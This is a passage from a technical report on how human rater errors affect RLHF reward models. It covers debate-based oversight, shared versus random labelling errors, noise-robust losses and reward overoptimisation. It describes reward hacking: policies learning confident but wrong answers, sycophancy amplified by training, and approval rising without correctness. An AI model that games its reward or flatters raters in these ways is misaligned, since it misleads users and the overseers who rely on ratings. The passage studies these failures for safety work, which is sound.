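The first tests were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the full text did no better with these arguments than without them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same researchers, added a round of counter-arguments, and the arguments again made little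 difference to how well judges did.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debate team, who had read a science-fiction story. The judge could not read the story, but could ask questions and continue for as many rounds as seemed useful. Debaters could show the judge short quotes, which the system marked as genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

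Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultations, and the debates were about a third shorter. When an adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. In about half of the consultations that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get a dishonest adviser to reveal the crucial evidence, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the debaters. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultations. GPT-4 repeated its quotes and seldom responded well to its opponent. It was also bad at lying, so judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Better models should debate more skilfully, but they will also be more convincing advisers when they are wrong.

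Later work supports both halves of that prediction. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that several experiments, including one by Khan and colleagues in 2024, found that judges were less accurate with a single adviser than with two debaters when the adviser was wrong half the time. McAleese and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues also found judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment that found the opposite effect with a single adviser, where judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate.

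In all of these successes, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, which seems to matter a great deal. Jain and colleagues tried a simple debate on their 280 hard sentences, showing workers one AI output that argued for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". The workers could also search the web. They were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unaided workers, a difference that could be due to chance. They did not over-rely on the AI, but it also did not help them when it was right. The two outputs together were twice as long as any other form of help, so workers may have ignored them.

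#### Recent trials with human judges

Two newer trials used real-world questions on which people may already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debates about COVID-19 with judges who held different beliefs about it. Human judges were 70.1% accurate, while AI judges that imitated particular people's backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each claim in three turns of up to 100 words, with no source text to quote from.

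Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among judges who consulted a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower and had more room to improve, so the final scores are a better comparison. Those scores are consistent with 53 of 92 people answering correctly after a debate and 39 of 80 after a consultation, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The improvement within the debate group was statistically significant.

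An accuracy of 57.6% is also low for training data. A label with that accuracy carries about 2% as much information as an error-free one, by the formula (2p − 1)², where p is the accuracy. Reading 600 words of debate takes roughly two and a half minutes, which adds about $1.30 per label at $31 an hour.

Combining judges' answers and filtering them by confidence both improved the labels. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy after the debate was 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question with each other did not improve accuracy. Across the debate and discussion groups, judges were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, but those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time. A team collecting labels could keep those high-confidence labels and send the other items to experts.

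Debate therefore looks most useful when the evidence is too long for a rater to read, such as a large set of documents behind a report, and the system can prove that quotes are genuine. If a rater can look up the answer, showing the relevant source is simpler and has worked better. Judges also need to wait for replies before deciding. In a third of the wrongly judged debates that Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind.

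### When the assistant shares the model's mistakes

The main objection to AI help is that the assistant may have the same blind spots as the model it is judging, because developers often build both from the same model or train them on similar data. If neither has learned that ibuprofen can be harmful with lisinopril, the assistant will find nothing wrong with output A, and the rater may then choose A with more confidence than before.

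Existing experiments show that an AI assistant can help raters even when it shares an origin with the model being rated. Saunders and colleagues used the same model to write summaries and to criticise them, and its critiques helped people find flaws. McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT from the same base model as ChatGPT, and it found errors in ChatGPT's answers. A model can make a mistake when generating text and still detect it when reviewing that text.

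When an AI assistant reports no flaws in an output, that is only weak evidence that the output is good. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw to a person. They found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models got larger, so a model may detect a problem that it doesn't explain. Their comparison also can't reveal flaws that a model neither detects nor explains.

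Planted flaws help to reveal some of a critic's blind spots. McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs and check that the critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. But the researchers say these human-chosen bugs differ considerably from the mistakes models make naturally. They also warn that a critic may remove some human biases from the labels while adding consistent new ones, which could make the trained model worse. They did not train a model on the improved labels to test this.

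None of these studies compared critics from the same family as the judged model with critics from a different family, so it is unclear how much using another developer's critic helps. The benefit may be modest, since models from two developers in Gehrmann's experiment agreed with each other more often than with the human labels.

Retrieved evidence is probably the safest kind of help in this respect, because the words come from outside the model. In the study by Jain and colleagues, versions of Gemini wrote both the sentences and the fact-checks, but quotes did not lower workers' accuracy when the fact-checker's verdict was wrong. However, the model chose what to search for and which quotes to show. If it searches for "ibuprofen safe dose" instead of "ibuprofen lisinopril", every quote may be genuine, but none will mention the kidneys. Raters therefore need to be able to run their own searches.

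A planner can measure the problem with gold items that the assistant gets wrong. Half the raters label them with its help and half without. If the helped raters accept more wrong outputs, the assistant is adding a shared error, even if it raises their accuracy on the whole gold set. The painkiller question belongs in this test if the assistant prefers A. A random sample might contain only a few such items, so the planner should first run the assistant on a large gold set and collect its mistakes.

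## Training the reward model: which rater errors cancel and which are learned

Raters make some mistakes even with better tasks, rubrics and AI help, and those mistakes go into the reward model's training data. Independent errors mostly cancel out over many labels, but the reward model learns the errors that raters share.

### Errors unrelated to the outputs

Suppose a rater would choose output A with probability p, and that slips then flip a share e of all labels at random. A label favours A if the rater chose A and no slip occurred, or chose B and a slip did:

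P(label favours A) = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

Subtracting ½ from both sides shows how far A is ahead of an even split:

P(label favours A) − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Random flips therefore shrink A's lead but don't reverse it as long as e is below 50%. At 50% the lead disappears, and above that the labels favor the worse output. If 25% of labels are flipped, the lead halves, which roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it.

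The gap between the two scores shrinks as well, because the reward model learns whatever gap reproduces the labels.

| Chance of choosing A without flips | With 25% flips | Score gap without flips | With 25% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 62% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 88% | 69% | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 72.5% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 75% | No limit | 1.1 |

The largest gaps in score shrink the most, so a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one can end up with similar penalties, although both still score below the better answer.

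Real error rates differ between items. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) states that preference data typically has more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. If raters flip 5% of labels on easy questions and 45% on hard ones, a true gap of 1 between two responses shrinks to about 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.1 on the hard ones. The better response still scores higher in both cases, but a policy trained on these scores gains about nine times as much reward from an improvement on an easy question as from the same improvement on a hard one.

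### Why accuracy on held-out labels misleads

Developers usually test a reward model on labels they kept out of training, and those labels contain errors too. Suppose a reward model ranks 95% of pairs correctly and 25% of the test labels are randomly flipped. It matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 72.5%

A perfect reward model would score only 75% on this test, so a developer who sees 72.5% may wrongly conclude that the model is poor. If m is the measured accuracy and a known share e of the test labels is randomly flipped, the true accuracy is (m − e) / (1 − 2e). Here e is 25%, so the model's true accuracy is 95%.

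Shared errors are worse, because a reward model that repeats them scores higher than a correct one. The raters in the earlier example all choose the same wrong output on 30% of items and are right 95% of the time on the rest. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly would match 66.5% of their labels. One that repeats their mistake on the 30% and is right on the rest would match 96.5%. A developer who compares the two on held-out labels from these raters will pick the second model.

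In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) saw a milder version of this with Anthropic's public preference data. They tested reward models on the original validation labels, labels from GPT-4, and the pairs where the two agreed. The standard reward model did better on the original labels than versions trained to resist bad labels. On the other two sets, its accuracy fluctuated, while the noise-resistant versions were stable and did better overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that the standard model had overfitted to errors in the data. GPT-4 has its own biases, so a small set of expert labels would have been a stronger check.

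### Errors that follow a feature

Now suppose that a correct answer is worth one point more than a wrong one to a judge who can check it, and that tone is worth nothing. The judge chooses the correct answer 73% of the time, with the other 27% left to slips and minor differences of taste. Raters who cannot check as well also give 1.5 points for a confident tone. When the correct answer is hesitant and the wrong one is confident, the gap is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the logistic function gives

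1 / (1 + e^0.5) = 38%

Here e is the constant 2.718, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. With 100 labels on pairs like this, the measured share could easily fall between 28% and 48%. With 10,000 labels, it would fall between 37% and 39%. More data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the raters' preference for the wrong answer.

Hiring more careful raters doesn't help either. If random slips had also flipped a quarter of these labels, 44% would have favoured the correct answer, and eliminating those slips would have lowered the share to 38%.

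The same error is hard to notice in an average. The next table shows a hypothetical dataset in which the two answers sound equally confident in half of the pairs, the correct one sounds more confident in a quarter, and the wrong one sounds more confident in the remaining quarter.

| Kind of pair | Share of pairs | Raters choose the correct answer | Reward model scores the correct answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|
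| Equal tone | 50% | 73% | Always |
| Correct answer more confident | 25% | 92% | Always |
| Wrong answer more confident | 25% | 38% | Never |
| All pairs | 100% | 69% | 75% |

The last column assumes enough data for the reward model to learn the raters' preferences exactly. The model is then more accurate than the raters overall, because their random errors cancel out, but less accurate on the misleading quarter. A rater sometimes picks the hesitant correct answer about ibuprofen, but the reward model always scores the confident wrong one higher.

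Tests of reward models show a similar pattern. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports results on RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of right and wrong answers separately. One earlier model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, ranked the right answer first in 88.9% of pairs where style favoured it, 71.9% where style was matched and 42.1%, worse than chance, where style favoured the wrong answer. The test doesn't show whether this bias towards style came from human raters, AI-labelled data or the underlying language model.

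### What happens when researchers flip labels

Researchers can easily test the calculation for random errors by deliberately flipping labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) did this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, using four public preference datasets and four language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, 13 of the 16 reward models kept over 90% of their best accuracy. The predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as more labels were flipped, as the formula predicts.

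Shen and colleagues describe the datasets as extremely tolerant of noise, but they measure tolerance by the share of its best accuracy that a reward model keeps, which makes losses look small. Guessing between two outputs gives 50% accuracy, so a model with a best accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing. The lowest share was 78.9%, for Llama2-7B on Anthropic's data, so that model may have lost much of what it had learned.

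*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones, which does less damage than flipping them because a random label is sometimes right. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell only from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, and to 53.2% when all were. Accuracy on safety questions fell little unless all the labels were random. This fits the formula, since the preferred answer starts with a larger lead when nearly everyone agrees on a pair.

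Rater errors can affect a policy differently from a reward model. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained small policies with DPO on summaries and dialogue. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct, so they could set the error rate exactly. They measured how often this reward model preferred the trained policy's outputs to those of its starting version.

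When the error rate was below 30%, an increase of ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat its starting version at a 45% error rate, but not at 50%.

The drop may be so sudden because each label carries so little information at high error rates. If a fraction e of labels is flipped, each label carries (1 − 2e)² times as much information as an error-free one. That is 16% when 30% of labels are flipped, 4% at 40% and 1% at 45%. A dataset large enough to absorb 30% errors may be far too small for 45%.

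Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of error in preference labels: labels flipped at random, labels flipped more often when two outputs are close in quality, and labels flipped by random mistakes in each output's score. They found that all three did similar harm at the same rate and concluded that the rate matters more than the type. But none of the three consistently favoured a feature such as length or tone, so the experiment supports that conclusion only for errors that raters don't share.

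Results from games and robotics vary more. In Atari games, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer error-free labels. Random errors alone would explain this if raters were wrong about 11% of the time, because (1 − 2 × 0.11)² is roughly 0.6. The researchers also suggest inconsistency between contractors and uneven timing of the labels as causes. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) measured error rates of 5% to 10%, close to that estimate. Errors at that level barely affected performance in most games but seriously reduced it in Montezuma's Revenge. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), error rates of up to 20% cut the returns of some standard methods by as much as 73% on particular datasets.

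Random errors can also make it harder for the reward model to rule out irrelevant features. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that labelling errors combined with distracting features greatly reduced performance, and that adding more of the noisy data seemed to reduce it further. The formula assumes unlimited data and a model that doesn't memorise labelling errors, neither of which is guaranteed in a real training run.

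### Mistakes in real labels

Experiments that deliberately flip labels can't show how often real raters make shared errors. One sign of shared errors is an error rate above 50%, which random mistakes alone wouldn't produce in a large dataset. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels contradicted the true reward in 60% of pairs for one version of a task in which a simulated robot hand handles a pen, and in 55% for another. The paper treats this as very heavy noise, but raters seem more likely to have consistently judged something the reward formula doesn't measure, such as how smooth the movement looked. If so, more labels would make the learned reward worse.

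Wang and colleagues looked for mistakes in Anthropic's data without a gold set. They trained ten reward models on the same labels in different random orders, and averaged how much higher each pair's chosen output scored than the rejected one. For about a quarter of the pairs, the rejected output scored higher on average.

To check this measure, they had GPT-4 relabel the validation data. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54.4% of those near zero and only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Wang and colleagues then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the training data:

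- The two tenths with the lowest averages produced models that did worse than guessing.
- The next two tenths produced models that did about as well as guessing.
- The remaining six tenths produced useful models.

Reversing the labels in the lowest fifth made those pairs useful too. Reward models trained with corrected or softened labels also made reinforcement learning steadier. GPT-4 Turbo rated the resulting policies clearly better on harmful prompts, with a smaller gain on ordinary requests.

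This is good evidence that the method finds isolated mistakes, but it would fail on shared ones because all ten models were trained on labels from the same raters. If those raters chose the confident wrong answer 62% of the time, the models would score it higher too. The method would then flag the 38% of labels that were right, and reversing them would make every label on those pairs wrong.

#### Fewer labels from more reliable raters

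Research on machine translation lets us compare many unreliable labels with a few better ones. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) describes an earlier project in which users of an online shop gave 148,000 star ratings to about 70,000 translated product titles. Training on these ratings failed, and the researchers suspected that the users had been unreliable.

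For the new study, students fluent in German and English judged 800 translations of sentences from TED talks. Sixteen rated single translations on a five-point scale, and 14 compared pairs. Agreement was low for both, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23 for the ratings and 0.24 for the comparisons. Adjusting each student's ratings for how strict the student was and how widely the ratings varied raised alpha on the five-point scale to 0.28. Keeping only the eight students most consistent on repeated items raised it to 0.51. For pairs, keeping the five most consistent students raised alpha to 0.39.

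A reward model trained on the adjusted ratings tracked translation quality better than one trained on the pairs. Using the first model in reinforcement learning improved translations by over one point on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Training on 800 judged translations thus produced an improvement that training on 148,000 ratings had not, but reliability may not explain all of the difference, because product titles and lectures are different material.

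The adjustment for strictness can remove one rater's bias but not a bias that all the students share, such as preferring fluent English to an accurate translation, because that bias is also in the average.

#### When disagreement hardly matters

Weak agreement between labels doesn't always produce a weak policy. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared labels from a crowd with computer-generated ones on simulated standing, walking and running tasks. Policies trained on the two kinds of labels could perform similarly even when the labels did not agree strongly. Training only on examples where people agreed with each other brought no meaningful improvement.

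Both results make sense if most of the disagreement was about close calls. Mislabelling two nearly equal attempts at walking does little harm, so discarding such pairs helps little. Anyone can also see whether a figure has fallen over, so raters were less likely to make errors from lack of knowledge. The results are less reassuring about questions like the ibuprofen one, where one answer is much better but the rater can't tell.

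### What human and AI curation add

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI tested several ways of improving existing labels. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checking and filtering. People verified a small set under strict rules, then language models labelled many more pairs after being shown similar human-verified examples. The team also trained a reward model during the process and collected more labels for the kinds of pairs it still got wrong.

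In an early version of the dataset with 16 million preference pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial reward model. Adding checked pairs improved it steadily, and about 290,000 of them were enough to beat the best earlier open model, which was nearly nine times as large.

In smaller experiments, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score on reward-model tests by 0.1 points, and human curation raised it by 2.3. In a further experiment, the same annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs, but what they had to work with varied between sets.

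| What annotators had | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| Reward model before new labels | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two outputs | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for judging that pair | 72.1 |
| Also a strict procedure with search engines, AI assistants and code execution | 74.2 |

The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4-point gain from ordinary labelling could be chance. The 3.2-point gain from the full procedure is much harder to attribute to chance. Since the same people produced all the labels, the difference comes from how they worked and what they could look up. This result is especially useful to planners because many projects still collect preference data through ordinary labelling.

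The finished models also relied less on style. The 8-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama ranked the right answer first in 86.5% of the RM-Bench pairs where style favoured the wrong one. Adding discarded pairs to the training data, with their labels reversed, raised this to 93.5%. Better labels can therefore remove much of a learned bias, at least on tests of this kind. Smaller models trained on the same data did much worse on the same test pairs, so the data was not the only factor.

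### Labels from AI models

Developers who can't afford such a procedure often use AI labels instead. Gao and colleagues collected published error rates and found similar ranges for human and AI labels. On one set of questions, crowd workers gave wrong preferences in 19% to 37% of cases and AI judges in 15% to 34%. On a dataset from Meta, AI labels disagreed with the reference labels about 41% of the time.

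Human and AI labels with similar error rates may not be equally useful. Two tired people usually make different mistakes, but AI judges may well repeat each other's, so AI-labelled data may contain more shared errors and fewer independent ones. Extra AI labels are cheap, but they add little on the pairs that the AI judge gets wrong. This could be why Skywork's AI-only filtering gained just 0.1 points, although Liu and colleagues also suspect that their AI judges were too weak.

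AI labels can still produce the better policy. Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on labels from either GPT-4 Turbo or people. Three annotators compared the two models' answers to 160 questions without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred the model trained on AI labels 63 times and the one trained on human labels 46 times, with 51 ties. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in ten. With a different training method, human labels gave the higher test score.

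The Skywork results suggest a compromise in which a language model is shown similar pairs with human-verified labels before it judges a new one. Labels produced this way improved the reward model by 0.9 points more than unguided AI labels did. Each expert judgement could then influence many AI labels, including those on other questions about drug interactions, but any mistake in the verified examples would spread in the same way.

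### Loss functions that allow for errors

A developer can also keep the labels and change the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The standard loss treats every label as correct. A common alternative, label smoothing, assumes that a share e of labels is wrong and mixes two penalties:

loss = (1 − e) × penalty if the label is right + e × penalty if the label is wrong

The mixed loss is lowest when the model gives the chosen output a probability of 1 − e. With e at 10%, training stops widening the gap between the two outputs' reward scores at about 2.2, whereas the standard loss would keep widening it for a pair with a single label. Conservative DPO (cDPO) applies the same idea to training a policy directly.

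Robust DPO (rDPO) uses a different correction. It gives the penalty for the recorded label a larger weight and subtracts part of the penalty for the opposite label:

loss = [(1 − e) × penalty if right − e × penalty if wrong] / (1 − 2e)

If slips flip a share e of labels at random, training can correct for them by using a weighted sum of two losses, one for the recorded label and one for the opposite label. The terms that the slips add then cancel on average, leaving the loss for unflipped labels. When e is 25%, the weights are 1.5 for the recorded label and −0.5 for the opposite label. This correction makes training more variable, and the problem becomes severe as e approaches one half.

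The evidence for these methods is mixed. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested label flips whose probability depended on the item, and found that ordinary DPO got worse quickly as flips increased. cDPO and rDPO held up moderately well, and a new method that estimates each label's chance of being wrong did best. In robotics, *B-Pref* (2021) found only marginal gains from label smoothing.

Devanathan and colleagues got the opposite result for cDPO. They scored models on MT Bench, a set of questions whose answers GPT-4 marks out of ten. The table gives results for human labels.

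| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.76 | 6.56 |
| 25% | 6.73 | 6.28 |
| 50% | 6.70 | 6.34 |
| 75% | 6.58 | 5.38 |

cDPO did worse at every rate, and tuning both methods at 5% flips didn't change the order. But ordinary DPO scored 6.72 with no flips, slightly below the 6.75 of the model before any preference training. It then lost only 0.14 points when three-quarters of the labels were reversed. A test on which mostly reversed labels do nearly as well as the originals can't show much about handling noise. The study is a warning against assuming that cDPO is harmless, but it doesn't settle whether the method works where label quality affects the result.

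Losses that assume random flips can also make a shared error worse. Take the pairs on which 38% of labels favour the correct, hesitant answer, and suppose the developer corrects for 25% random flips. The correction treats the raters' true preference as

(0.38 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.50) = 26%

The trained model would now favour the confident answer more strongly than the raters did. Estimating error rates separately for each item could avoid this, but only if something other than the raters' majority shows where they are wrong.

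### When a model exceeds its labellers

A reward model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, as the tone example showed. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation when a more capable model learns from a less capable labeller. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied it at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using small language models in place of human raters:

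1. They trained a weak model on gold labels and had it label new items.
2. They trained a strong model on the weak model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on gold labels, to see how well it could do.

The result is the share of the gap that the student closes. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the strong model trained on gold labels 80%, the student has closed half the gap.

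On language tasks such as answering questions about a text, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap between that model's performance and the performance of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Adding a loss term that reinforced GPT-4's confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. But reward models trained on ChatGPT's preference data typically recovered only about 10% of the gap, so the results on language tasks are a poor guide to how much a better base model will improve a reward model.

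A reward model improves on its raters' judgments when it already has the relevant knowledge and the raters' mistakes don't form a pattern that is easy to learn. A strong model may have been trained on many texts that mention that ibuprofen can be harmful with lisinopril. If raters are right somewhat more often than not about such questions, their labels can be enough to teach it to reward accuracy. If the labels consistently favour reassurance, the simplest rule that fits them is to reward reassurance, and the model doesn't use its medical knowledge.

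*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that, in an idealised problem of predicting numbers, the student's improvement over the weak labeller is at least as large as its disagreement with the labels. A student that reproduces every label gains nothing. Outside those idealised conditions, disagreement doesn't prove improvement, because the student may also reject correct labels.

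Burns and colleagues caution that human errors may be easier for future models to imitate than small models' errors were for the models in their experiments, because the training text of future models contains so much human judgement. If so, a larger reward model could copy the raters' preference for confident answers more exactly. A planner can check for this by comparing the reward model with its raters only on gold pairs that mislead people.

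### Filter, reweight, relabel or change the loss

The remedies differ in what they can do about each kind of error.

| Choice | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Filter out doubtful labels | Helps if errors are common and labels plentiful | Removes correct minority labels if the filter relies on agreement |
| Give some labels more weight | Helps if the weights follow measured accuracy | Helps if gold items show who is right on the misleading pairs |
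| Relabel | More labels from similar raters are enough | Needs raters with the missing knowledge or tools |
| Change the loss | Can limit overconfidence or correct for a known flip rate | Helps only if the loss includes the feature that misleads raters |

Filtering can also do more harm than good. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a reward model that filters suspicious labels with a more advanced one that doesn't, using simulated robotics tasks. Without added errors, the unfiltered model scored 77.4 and the filtered one 67.3. When the researchers flipped a further 30% of labels, the unfiltered model fell to 57.0 and the filtered one only to 59.8. On a set of manipulation tasks with more consistent labels, the filtered model did no better than a simple model without a filter (62.5% success against 62.7%). Yuan and colleagues suggest that the filter was discarding genuine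 close calls. Filtering also helped little when the labels came from more people with different criteria.

To choose a remedy, a planner can take a few hundred pairs whose correct answer is known and group them by whether the wrong answer is more confident, longer or closer to the user's opinion. If raters are about equally accurate in every group, their errors are probably independent of those features, and more labels or a noise-tolerant loss should work. If accuracy falls below 50% in one group, the reward model will learn to prefer the wrong answers in that group.

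If a feature such as tone can be measured, the developer can add a separate term for it when training the reward model, so that the predicted choice depends on the quality score plus a term for the difference in tone. The policy then trains on the quality score alone. In the example, the tone term would account for the 1.5 points and leave the one point for correctness in the quality score. This works only when raters give some weight to correctness. If no rater knows about the drug interaction, removing the effect of tone leaves no preference for the right answer. It may also remove a useful signal in fields where confident answers tend to be more accurate.

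Expert relabelling supplies knowledge that ordinary raters lack, but a handful of expert labels won't be enough if they count the same as the others. On the misleading pairs, ordinary raters choose correctly 38% of the time and a qualified judge 73%, so experts would have to label about 35% of these pairs before most labels were correct. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with 2,500 misleading ones, that is roughly 870 labels, or about $16,000 at $18.50 each. The planner can reduce the number by replacing ordinary labels on the worst pairs first, or by giving each expert label the weight of several ordinary ones.

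## Optimising a model against flawed ratings, and checking the result

A reward model that misjudges only a few outputs can still lead to a policy that is often wrong, because training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including wrong ones that raters would approve.

### How rare errors become common

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 2% of a policy's answers about drug interactions are wrong but so reassuring that the reward model scores them above all the others. Users get such an answer 2% of the time with one answer per prompt, 28% of the time with the best of 16 (1 − 0.98^16), and 73% of the time with the best of 64. The reward model is the same in each case, and it could still do well in an ordinary accuracy test because only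 about 4% of random pairs would contain one of these answers.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect but works more gradually. When a reassuring wrong answer scores well, the update makes similar answers more likely, so the next batch contains more of them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes one case, in which training against a reward model that favours agreement with the user can make a policy accept false premises more often.

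The harm also depends on whether the policy can produce a correct answer. In the earlier example about tone, the reward model gave one point for a correct answer and 1.5 for a confident one, so a confident correct answer scored highest, at 2.5. A policy that has learned about ibuprofen and lisinopril can reach that score, but one that hasn't can gain only by sounding surer. Flawed ratings therefore do the most damage on questions where a convincing answer is easier to produce than a correct one.

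### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far optimisation can go before it does harm. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of raters. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of outputs labelled by the large model, then optimised a policy against each small model and scored the results with the large one.

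They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is larger the further the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's scores closely followed two formulas:

Best-of-n: gain in quality = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gain in quality = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces that improvement. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Quality then falls, and the whole gain is gone when d reaches 5. The small reward model's own score kept rising after true quality had peaked, so a developer watching only that score would have missed the decline.

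Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, among the answers the raters saw, longer ones may always be better, so the reward model learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, even though the extra length doesn't improve them. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. InstructGPT's developers had used a penalty on KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training earlier, but they warn that the result may depend on the training settings.

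These curves don't reflect human raters' errors. The large reward model's labels were correct by definition, so the experiment measured only the gap between the proxy reward and the human reward. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labellers may also choose outputs that only appear to match what they want. With human raters, the curve would peak where approval was highest, and correctness might have peaked earlier or never risen.

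*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a proof that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n sampling. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but that each round brings a smaller gain. If the raters share an error, the fresh labels will contain it too.

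More labels also allow more optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes roughly log M, more optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. Because of the logarithm, raising the achievable gain by 41% takes the square of the number of comparisons, such as a million instead of a thousand.

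The formula fitted well with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and almost as well when random noise had reversed 33.6% of the labels. But Aouad and colleagues also used a reward model in place of raters, and they selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy. Because the noise was random, the result doesn't cover errors that raters share.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't guarantee that training against it will produce a good policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied language models that judge outputs by writing a verdict. Those that reasoned first were more accurate on fixed tests than those that answered at once, but they usually produced worse policies. A developer therefore has to test the trained policy as well as the reward model.

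### When approval rises without correctness

Wen and colleagues used real raters to test whether RLHF can raise raters' approval without making outputs more correct. They trained open models with seven billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult algorithmic problem.

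They used three training rewards:

- **Task-specific, for questions.** A reward model learned from people who had judged answers and arguments of the same kind without a time limit.
- **General, for questions.** A reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, the website now called Arena.
- **Simple tests, for programs.** The team had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of a problem's tests. They chose this rule because student programmers mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another.

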